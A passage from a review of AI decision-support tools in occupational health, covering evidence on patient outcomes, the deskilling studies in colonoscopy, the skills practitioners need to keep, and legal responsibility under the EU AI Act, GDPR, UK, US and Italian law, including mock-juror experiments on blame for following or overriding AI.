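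Some studies do find better outcomes. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* describes a US study of 6,848 patients with pneumonia, in which the odds of death within 30 days were 38% lower with decision support. The review finds mixed results overall and distinguishes tools that are part of the clinical workflow from those that only send passive alerts. Being part of the workflow is not enough to improve outcomes, though, because the Kenyan LLM also appeared automatically in the record. Pneumonia may offer more room for improvement, since deaths are fairly common and the right treatment can prevent some of them.

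Most researchers do not measure patient outcomes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that the studies usually measured short-term performance on a task. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, still describe the effects on primary care patients as uncertain.

### Return to work, injury and wrongful exclusion

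None of the trials by Goh's, Agweyu's and Gommers's teams measured return to work, workplace injury or wrongful exclusion (keeping someone out of a job they could do safely). The researchers who tested the WORRK score in Switzerland were still collecting return-to-work data when they published.

The closest result comes from a trial by Granviken and colleagues on musculoskeletal pain, reviewed in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*. The trial measured work ability after 12 weeks, among other outcomes. Work ability is more relevant to occupational health than a diagnostic score, but it is not the same as return to work. A warehouse worker may be better able to work and still be at home because the employer has no lighter duties to offer.

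A physician can seldom find out whether a particular exclusion was wrongful, but a randomised trial could compare exclusions and injuries among workers assessed with and without a tool. Suppose practitioners declare 50 of 1,000 workers unfit without the tool and 30 of 1,000 with it. If serious injuries are no more common in the group assessed with the tool, most of the 20 extra exclusions in the other group were probably unnecessary.

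The trial would again have to be very large. If each of those 20 workers had a 5% risk of serious injury, letting them work would cause about one extra injury per 1,000 workers. If the usual rate were 2 per 1,000, a trial would need roughly 39,000 workers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Researchers could still use a smaller trial to count how many workers each group of practitioners declared unfit, and have a second physician, who had not seen the tool's advice, re-examine those workers.

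## Which skills must professionals keep, and does using a tool weaken them?

To catch a tool's mistakes, occupational health practitioners most need skills for gathering facts the tool lacks, such as taking a history and finding out what a job really involves. Whether using a tool weakens a professional's skills is uncertain. In a Polish study, experienced doctors found fewer growths in unaided colonoscopies after their clinics introduced AI, but two later studies found no such decline. All three studies are about searching for something on a screen, which is only a small part of occupational health work.

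### What the job requires

For *Operationalizing Clinical Competence among Occupational Physicians*, Mori, Shibata and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 occupational physicians in Japan about situations in which they had used clinical or ethical judgement. The physicians disagreed about how much clinical competence the job needs. One said that a sense of how an illness may worsen changes how you talk to the worker and the workplace. Another doubted that clinical skill has much to do with being a good occupational physician, and put more weight on a sound first assessment and on connecting workers with the right help.

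They agreed more when they described what they did. Mori and colleagues grouped the work into three domains:

| Domain | Examples |
|---|---|
| Statutory occupational health duties | Judging fitness for work and return to work, following up health examinations |
| Stakeholder negotiation and advice | Turning medical considerations into advice that supervisors and human resources staff can carry out |
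| Individualised support and follow-up | Arranging referrals, checking progress, explaining warning signs |

Five processes appeared in all three domains. The physicians had moved from treating patients to prevention and advice (role adaptation) and used their earlier specialty experience to judge function and risk (reinterpretation of prior clinical expertise). They took account of the law and company rules (legal and organisational responsiveness) and worked out recommendations with the people who would have to follow them (collaborative negotiation). They also reviewed past cases to improve their judgement (reflective learning).

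Mori and colleagues summarise what 12 physicians in one country said about their own work, and do not propose this as a standard of competence. The interview questions were not about software. Still, the summary suggests that a typical tool covers little of the job. A tool that forecasts sickness absence helps with one part of the first domain, but the physician still has to negotiate the adjustments and follow up the worker.

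Official training documents are older than many of the tools. Mori and colleagues cite the UK Faculty of Occupational Medicine's August 2022 specialty curriculum and the European Union of Medical Specialists' 2013 training requirements. Both predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so neither was written with today's LLMs in mind. The 2026 guidance for UK practitioners by Healey and colleagues does cover AI. Endoscopists, who examine the inside of the body with a camera, have had a European curriculum on the safe use of AI since 2026.

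### Skills that expose a tool's mistakes

Suppose a tool reviews the record of a vehicle technician with a cough. It rates his risk of occupational asthma as low and recommends a routine appointment in a year. The record contains his age, job title, smoking history and last lung function test, which was normal.

The nurse asks when the cough gets better, and he says it cleared up during two weeks in Spain. She asks what he did last week, rather than what his job is, and learns that he has been spraying cars since the painter left in April. She knows that many car paints contain isocyanates, a common cause of occupational asthma, so she asks about his mask and the ventilation. With his agreement she rings the manager, who mentions that the extraction fan broke in June. A single lung function test can be normal in someone with asthma, so she arranges for the technician to measure his breathing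 several times a day, at work and at home.

None of these facts was in the record, so a colleague who only reread it would probably have agreed with the tool. The nurse needed the technician to trust her, because a worker who fears for his job may not mention the cough. She did not need to know how the tool worked or to diagnose asthma herself. One of the Japanese physicians similarly described his or her contribution as widening the possibilities and suggesting which specialist a worker should see.

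Other mistakes show up only in a physical examination. A surgeon's letter may describe a shoulder operation as successful, and a tool that reads the letter may recommend a return to normal duties. But the worker may be a plasterer who still cannot raise his arm above his head. A physician can find this out in a few seconds by asking him to try.

### Skills that the tools create

Practitioners who use tools also have to judge them. Jimenez-Garcia, Domingo-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Health Competence and Attitudes Toward AI Among Health Care Professionals*, surveyed 229 health professionals, more than half of them nurses, in Spain in the winter of 2023–24. On a scale from 1 to 4, respondents rated their general competence with information technology highest, at 3.34, and their competence in evaluating and implementing digital solutions lowest, at 2.83. They rated their organisations'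 planning for such skills lower still, at 2.21. The respondents were volunteers rating their own competence, and a test might rank these skills differently.

Reading a validation study takes less statistics than many practitioners fear, because the main questions are who took part and what counted as a correct answer. A service could check whether its staff use base rates by asking them how likely a worker is to be ill if a tool with 90% specificity has flagged him. The right response is to ask for the base rate and the sensitivity.

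Practitioners also have to recognise when a person is unlike those in the data used to build or test the tool, because the tool will usually produce an answer anyway. Most validation studies include a table describing the participants, which a practitioner can compare with the worker. The Italian test of an LLM on fitness for work included only men, for example, so it cannot show how well the system would judge a pregnant electrician. Everyone differs from the participants in some way, so the practitioner has to decide whether the difference could affect the outcome, as pregnancy clearly could if the job involves heavy lifting.

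Recording reasons is also a skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses an opinion article by Sokol, who recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and that they give a reason beyond the system having produced it. A colleague can check a note such as "Has sprayed cars since April, job title unchanged", but would get little from "Overridden on clinical judgement". The more specific note may also prompt the service to look for other workers whose job titles are out of date.

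### Colonoscopy in Poland

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through relying on a tool that performs the task. The best-known evidence for it in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

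Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the system was on, so the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. They used past records to compare examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the introduction. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the system.

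| | Before the introduction, without AI | After the introduction, without AI | After the introduction, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

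The doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, in both periods, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination. They may therefore have missed mainly the less dangerous growths, but advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to rule out a large change.

### What else could explain the fall

This was an observational before-and-after study with no comparison centres that carried on without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused some or all of the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each inspection took.

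The patients examined without AI in the second period were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, but only by dividing patients into those under 60 and those aged 60 or over. This would not have accounted for a shift from patients in their late seventies to patients in their early sixties. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. However, the second group also contained more men, who have more adenomas than women, which should have raised the detection rate.

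The result with AI is a further reason for caution. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by about eight percentage points, yet doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without it in the first. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors' own performance may have dropped so far that the AI only partly made up for it. The difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

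The five women among the 19 doctors account for roughly two-thirds of the overall decline, though they did only about a quarter of the examinations. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Five doctors are too few to suggest that AI affects women more. The women's rate may have been unusually high that autumn by chance and then fallen back towards the average, as very high rates tend to do (regression to the mean). Budzyń and colleagues suggest this explanation for the centres that started with the highest rates.

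Many trials of AI compare doctors using it with doctors working without it for the day. If regular use of AI makes doctors worse on the days without it, as the fall in the Polish data may show, these trials exaggerate the benefit. In those data, AI seems to add 3 points compared with unaided examinations in the same months, but to subtract 3 compared with examinations done before the AI was introduced.

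### Replies and later studies

In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some loss of skill may be acceptable. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and give more attention to the rest. Van de Sande and colleagues call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the tool is absent, degraded or misleading.

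By that criterion, an occupational nurse can safely forget how to work out a worker's expected lung function from a printed table of ages and heights, but she needs to keep asking workers what they do all day, because that is how she would discover that the tool is using the wrong job.

Three of the study's authors replied to the letters, stressing that it was designed to generate hypotheses rather than reach definitive conclusions. One of them, Yuichi Mori (not the Mori of the interview study), also worked on a Norwegian trial with a different design.

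That trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) of 5 millimetres or more.

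| Colonoscopies done before the study | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 100 to 1,000 (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the starting odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end of that range corresponds to a fall from 28% to about 23%, so a decline nearly as large as the Polish one remains possible. The AI also made no clear difference to the experienced doctors while they were using it, so they may have had little reason to become dependent on it.

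Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be true. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A doctor who is used to prompts may watch the screen less closely on a day without them, then regain that attention once the prompts stop permanently. If so, the Polish decline was a temporary lapse of attention rather than a lost skill, though it would still matter to patients examined on days without AI.

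In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years at a centre where half of the endoscopy rooms had AI. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. Doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, and those who had started with low rates showed no significant change. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes this as reassuring, but notes that it comes from a single centre and that developers of the AI were on the study team. (The editorial also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, although the Polish study had none.)

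A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), disputes the reassuring interpretation. In Okumura's data, doctors found larger adenomas more often without AI, and invasive cancer more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. But the study was not randomised, so patients with more serious disease may instead have been examined without AI. This is plausible because an invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a small adenoma. Either way, a doctor's overall detection rate can hold steady while the more important findings change.

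It is also unclear how far this applies to work based on conversation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* extends the Polish result to mental health, but only by analogy. In occupational health, reading quarry workers' chest X-rays is the task most like colonoscopy. Taking a history is different because the practitioner has to think of the questions. An LLM that suggests questions might weaken that habit, or it might remind a tired nurse to ask about holidays. Colonoscopy studies cannot show which effect would be larger.

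### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

An experienced physician who stops practising a skill has already learned it and may regain it quickly, whereas a trainee who has always worked with a tool may never have learned it. *Ontological deskilling* describes how trainees can lose chances to repeat a task and be corrected when a tool does it for them. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) and *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* also express most concern about clinicians early in their careers, though neither article tests whether tools have this effect.

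An editorial reported in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that AI could become a crutch that hides a trainee's lack of skill until the AI is taken away. The Norwegian results are compatible with that concern. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After it was removed, they did about as well as at the start, once Pedersen and colleagues had allowed for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase. The less experienced doctors had apparently learned little from the prompts, but they had not measurably lost skill either. They had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so it does not show what happens to people who learn with AI from the start.

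A before-and-after study cannot detect that someone never learned a skill, because there is no earlier performance to compare. Researchers would have to train one group with the tool and another without it, then test both groups without it.

Occupational medicine may be especially vulnerable to this problem. Its physicians rely on reinterpreting clinical experience from earlier jobs, as the Japanese interviews show, but some enter the field straight after their basic hospital training. If these physicians have also used a tool for most of their assessments, they may have little experience of their own to reinterpret.

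### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, either in routine work or in simulation. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter published alongside theirs, want trainees to have such sessions and structured tests of competence. Neither letter reports a trial of this practice.

The Polish study gives reason to doubt that regular days without AI are enough to preserve doctors' skills. The doctors already had such days, and did almost half of their examinations in the second period unaided. If the decline was genuine, working without the tool did not prevent it. In Japan, doctors also did many examinations without AI, and their unaided performance did not decline. Neither study had a group that used AI for every examination, so neither shows whether the days without it helped.

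Practice may work better if practitioners learn how well they did. Feedback on outcomes has a good theoretical basis, since Kahneman and Klein consider it essential for developing skilled intuition. The editorial on Okumura's study suggests structured feedback for doctors with low detection rates, but none of the three colonoscopy studies tested this. An occupational health service could start by telephoning workers three months after their assessment and telling the practitioner what happened.

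In a blind second reading, another professional judges the case without seeing the tool's output or the first opinion. Comparing the two judgements could reveal that a practitioner's judgement is drifting towards the tool's. The MASAI breast-screening trial, which compared AI support with standard double reading, did not test whether the radiologists kept their unaided skill. A second reader who uses the same tool every day may also have drifted, so some of the cases should have known outcomes.

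Researchers have tested AI training more directly, but for a different purpose. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed wrong advice, though the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Even a successful course on judging AI output would not maintain a physician's ability to examine a shoulder. *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, a position statement from the British Society of Echocardiography, warns that over-reliance can develop unless operators have to stay engaged. Keeping them engaged depends as much on how a service organises the work as on training.

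Practitioners would get some practice on every case if they were asked to record their own forecast before seeing the tool's. Researchers have tested how this step affects the immediate decision. It may also help maintain skills, but the experiments described earlier did not measure that.

A service that introduces a tool one clinic at a time could run its own test for deskilling. An actor could play the vehicle technician for nurses in every clinic before the first clinics get the tool and again six months later. The nurses would assess him without the tool, and his cough would have a different hidden cause each time. The service would count how many nurses found out both what he really did at work and when his cough improved. Clinics still waiting for the tool would provide the comparison that the Polish study lacked.

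## Who is responsible when the professional follows or overrides the tool?

In the EU, the UK and the US, the professional who makes a decision is generally responsible for it, whether they followed the tool or overrode it. But a decision based on a tool's score does not always count in law as a human decision just because a professional signed it. Mock jurors judged radiologists more harshly for missing something that an AI had correctly flagged than for missing it without an AI. This section describes the law as of early October 2026.

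### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on human oversight. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The article names automation bias and requires providers to help overseers remain aware of it. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, and to disregard, override or reverse it in any particular situation. A tool that prevented a physician from finalising a report without accepting its recommendation would break this rule.

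The rule does not apply yet. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties (reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as some medical devices. The amending law also allows the Commission to limit Article 14 for such products where product law gives at least equal protection, so the eventual duties for medical software may differ.

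The list of sensitive uses includes systems that help public bodies decide who qualifies for benefits, so it could cover a tool for insurance physicians. It also includes some systems that employers use to allocate tasks or decide on dismissal. It is less clear whether the list covers a tool that only forecasts sickness absence for an occupational health service, and the answer may depend on what the employer does with the forecast.

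Organisations that provide or use AI already have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, though they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and predicts that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. A provider might claim to comply by putting a warning on the screen, but this would probably achieve little, since even trained physicians followed wrong advice in Qazi and colleagues' first trial. Providers also cannot control how many cases a service gives each physician in an afternoon. A separate article of the Act therefore requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

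### When a signature is not a human decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the AI Act does not displace it. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions, which include explicit consent, are narrower when the decision uses health data. An employer also may not be able to rely on consent, because a worker who fears for their job may not feel free to refuse.

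Suppose a tool marks 40 bus drivers as unfit for night work. The physician signs all 40 reports in an hour without opening the files, and the manager moves every driver to day shifts, which pay less. On paper, a doctor made these decisions, but guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require meaningful involvement by a person with the authority and competence to change the result. Someone who routinely applies a score without any real influence on the outcome does not meet that requirement.

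A physician who read each file, spoke to each driver and then agreed with the tool in all 40 cases would have made 40 human decisions, even though the agreement rate would be the same.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and sent it to a bank, which refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the agency could deny making a decision and the bank could not explain the score.

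The same gap could easily arise in occupational health, where a supplier can describe its tool as mere support, a physician may be unable to explain the score, and a manager can point to medical advice. The SCHUFA judgment concerned credit, and the Court did not define how strongly a score must influence a decision, so applying the judgment to fitness for work is an inference. Still, it suggests that signing off on a tool's output may not be enough to take a decision outside Article 22. The Commission proposed changes to the article in November 2025, so services should check its current wording.

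Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, describe the same problem in clinical terms. They call it "decision substitution" when a tool sold as decision support makes the decision in practice. This can happen even with a conscientious clinician, if nobody could assess all the factors behind the recommendation in the time available. It is then unclear who is responsible for the result.

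Janhonen and colleagues give the example of a tool that recommends sending a hospital patient home with physiotherapy. The patient cannot walk on level ground and lives in a building with stairs at the entrance and more stairs up to the bedroom, which the tool's data do not show. They link this kind of failure to a lawsuit accusing the US insurer United Healthcare of using an algorithm that consistently chose the cheapest discharge plan.

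### The rules in the UK and the US

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules, which took effect in February 2026. They permit more automated decisions, as long as people receive information about the decision and can comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A stricter rule remains for significant decisions that use health data, including most decisions about fitness for work. The new rules treat a decision as solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement, and a quick signature might not count as meaningful involvement in the UK either.

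The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates UK doctors, says they remain responsible for the decisions they take when using AI and should work within their competence. These duties are separate from liability in court, so the GMC can investigate a doctor even if no patient sues. It is unlikely to accept the software's recommendation as sufficient justification for a decision.

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Federal law exempts decision support for health professionals that meets four conditions, which the FDA explains in guidance that it revised in January 2026:

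- The software does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information about a patient or from sources such as guidelines.
- It supports a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It allows the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A chest X-ray classifier fails the first condition. A short risk score could meet the fourth by showing its items and weights. The revised guidance is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

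The fourth condition addresses Janhonen and colleagues' worry about opaque tools, but it concerns only what the software makes possible. A clinician with two minutes per patient may still accept a score without checking it, even when every item is on the screen. The FDA's rules also govern what manufacturers must do before selling a product, while state malpractice law mostly determines who pays if a patient comes to harm.

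### A named physician in Italy

Italy's Legislative Decree 81/2008 assigns the fitness judgement to the *medico competente*, the occupational physician whom the employer appoints to take charge of health surveillance. This physician declares each worker fit, fit with limitations or prescriptions, or temporarily or permanently unfit. The worker can challenge the judgement before a public supervisory body within 30 days. In the Italian test of an LLM, final medico-legal responsibility therefore stayed with the designated physician, as Vella and colleagues note. If the company had adopted the system's surveillance plan, which left out the drug tests for drivers, the physician would have been responsible for the omission.

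The decree also requires the physician to follow the code of ethics of the International Commission on Occupational Health (ICOH), which in most countries is only professional guidance. Under the code, a judgement about fitness must rest on good knowledge of the job and the workplace as well as the worker's health. Practitioners must explain the results to workers, tell them how to challenge an unfavourable conclusion, and keep their professional independence from the employer.

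The code rules out a judgement that rests only on a score, whether or not it mentions AI. A physician who declares a roofer unfit because a tool rated his risk as high, without finding out what he does on the roof, has not met the first of these duties. The physician's independence matters too, because the employer may have bought the tool and may prefer its answers.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

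A patient who sues for malpractice in the US or Germany generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, that the doctor breached it, and that the breach caused the injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). The standard is what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances, so a wrong decision is not necessarily negligent.

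A physician who follows a tool's bad advice can have a good defence if a careful colleague would also have accepted it. Suppose a tool rates a paint sprayer's asthma risk as low and nothing in his history or examination suggests otherwise. Accepting the rating may be reasonable even if he later turns out to have asthma. Accepting it would be much harder to defend if the sprayer had told the physician that his cough disappears every holiday.

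A physician who rejects good advice faces a different problem, because the record contains a warning that proved correct and the patient's lawyer can ask why the physician ignored it. The court is unlikely to hear about the warnings the physician was right to ignore, since those patients have no injury to sue over. In the earlier asthma example, a physician could correctly dismiss all 95 false flags and still be sued for dismissing a true one.

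Patients have had less success holding developers responsible. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article about the UK and Ireland, describes courts as reluctant to do so. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 review, adds that an opaque tool makes it hard to prove what caused an error. New EU rules on defective products, which apply from 9 December 2026, should make this easier because they treat software as a product and allow courts to presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The rules cover injuries, but not wages someone lost only because a tool wrongly led to their exclusion from a job.

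A worker in that position may not be able to sue the doctor either. In *Kapfunde v Abbey National* (1998), a doctor had advised a bank that a job applicant was likely to be absent more than average. The English Court of Appeal held that the doctor owed the applicant no duty of care. The doctor had only read the applicant's medical questionnaire, so the ruling may not protect a physician who examines an existing employee. Workers may also have discrimination claims against the employer. Still, an injured worker will often find it easier to sue than a worker whom a physician wrongly excluded, which gives physicians a legal reason to be cautious whatever the tool recommends.

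### What mock jurors decided

Researchers have used invented lawsuits to study how AI advice affects blame. In *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims*, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues gave 282 adults a case about a patient with signs of a stroke. The treating physician needed to rule out a brain bleed before giving a drug that can make bleeding worse. An AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleed. The patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

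AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) compares two groups of participants who read about a radiologist's use of AI. In the group told that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the AI flagged it, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. In the group told that the radiologist had looked twice, before and after seeing the AI's result, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did.

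The difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says participants were "almost 50% more likely" to side against the radiologist after one reading, but the relative increase calculated from the counts is 41%.

The radiologist who read the scan twice missed the bleed both times and was no more accurate, so participants seem to have given credit for the more careful procedure. They may have valued the extra reading itself or the independent opinion the radiologist formed before seeing the flag. A third version, with both readings after the flag, would have separated these explanations. Reading the scan before seeing the flag may also reduce automation bias, but that is a separate reason for doing it.

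The same research group published an earlier experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025 that included cases without AI. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) describes how 1,334 US adults judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows the share who sided with the patient or family.

| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
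|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it, and participants knew that only 1% of its "normal" results were wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

When the AI had missed the same problem, participants were not clearly less likely to blame the radiologist unless they knew how rarely the AI missed anything. They were considerably more likely to blame the radiologist when the AI had found the problem. In another version, participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), information about error rates made participants more sympathetic to radiologists. This seems reasonable, because overriding an AI whose flags are wrong half the time is much easier to justify than overriding one whose flags are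 nearly always right.

The 53% in the *Nature Health* experiment is close to the 56% who blamed the radiologist for the brain bleed without AI. A first reading may therefore remove most of the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI, though the two figures come from different participants in separate studies.

### When the tool recommends unusual treatment

Other experiments concern advice about treatment, where a doctor may have to choose between the tool and normal practice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked US adults to judge a case in which a woman had ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much. The doctor accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision,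 so a higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the experiment in the US and Germany. They included 248 German physicians because German courts usually rely on independent medical experts instead of juries.

| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
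| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted nonstandard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected nonstandard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The doctor who rejected standard advice had the lowest average rating in every group. That doctor departed from both the AI and normal practice, so overriding the AI does not fully explain the low rating. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's advice. In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 1.2 points lower if the AI had recommended a higher dose. In 2023, the gap among US adults was 0.4 points. Attitudes may have changed, but the two studies also recruited participants through different companies and excluded many who failed checks.

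Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that people judged accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice as equally reasonable. Their test counted two ratings as equivalent if they differed by less than half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points. This margin is wider than the 0.7-point gap they treat as a real penalty for rejecting standard advice. The confidence interval rules out a large difference for US adults, but German physicians could still rate accepting nonstandard advice as up to about 0.7 points more reasonable than rejecting it.

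A practitioner should not read the table as advice to follow the tool. As Tobia and colleagues point out, the ratings assume that the patient has already come to harm, and the doctor's decision also affects how likely harm is:

risk of losing a claim = chance of harm × chance of being found liable if harm occurs

Suppose that accepting a tool's advice carries a 10% chance of harm and rejecting it a 4% chance. Even if courts held doctors liable for 50% of the injuries that followed acceptance and 75% of those that followed rejection, the risk of liability would be 5% for accepting and 3% for rejecting, assuming that every injured patient sues. A doctor with good evidence that the advice is wrong is usually safer overriding it.

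### What mock jurors cannot show about courts

Participants in these studies read a short description and answered questions online. Real jurors hear expert witnesses for both sides, may learn why the radiologist disagreed with the AI, and discuss the case with each other. If juries of 12 were drawn at random from each group in the *Nature Health* experiment, a majority would initially favour the patient in about 94% of juries after one reading and 47% after two. Discussion could therefore widen the gap between the groups if minorities tend to give way, or narrow it if good arguments persuade people.

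Most malpractice claims settle before trial. Lawyers' guesses about jurors still influence those settlements, as do legal costs and the doctor's wish to avoid publicity. The German physicians came from four university hospitals, and many may never have served as court experts.

All the cases involved serious physical harm to a patient. None involved a worker who lost a job because a physician followed a wrong "unfit" recommendation. People might be more forgiving of that mistake because it looks cautious, or less forgiving because the worker seemed to have lost their livelihood to a machine.

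### Does responsibility protect patients or discourage disagreement?

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers behind the *Nature Health* experiment, argues that radiologists risk too much by disagreeing with AI. If they disagree and are wrong, he told Penn State, "this will be used against you". Patients then face unnecessary scans and anxiety. In occupational health, a physician with the same fear might restrict every woodworker the asthma tool flags, including the 95 who do not have the disease.

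However, these experiments tested how people judge clinicians, not whether fear of liability changes what clinicians do. Liability clearly does not make clinicians accept all of a tool's advice, since prescribers override most drug-interaction alerts even though hospital systems often record each one. It may have more influence on decisions that could lead to a large claim, such as whether a scan shows a brain bleed. Tobia and colleagues expect the legal incentive to accept AI advice to grow as AI becomes more common, because people judge what is reasonable partly by what is usual.

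The argument for keeping clinicians responsible is that it gives them a reason to check the tool's advice. Janhonen and colleagues list greater accountability for users as one way to reduce complacency. A nurse who could blame the software for a missed case of asthma would have less reason to ring the manager about a broken extraction fan. The practitioner is also often the only person in the process who has both met the worker and understood the medical evidence. Moving all the responsibility to suppliers could make alert fatigue worse, because a supplier that fears lawsuits may add warnings for every remote possibility.

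This argument is convincing only where the practitioner can check the tool's advice. If the physician in the bus example is held responsible for 40 reports an hour, the drivers have someone to blame, but she still lacks the time to read their files. A single physician also cannot notice that a tool underestimates the same risk in a thousand workers at other companies. It would be fairer, and probably safer, to hold practitioners responsible for facts they could reasonably have found, services for the time and information they give practitioners, and suppliers for errors built into the tool.

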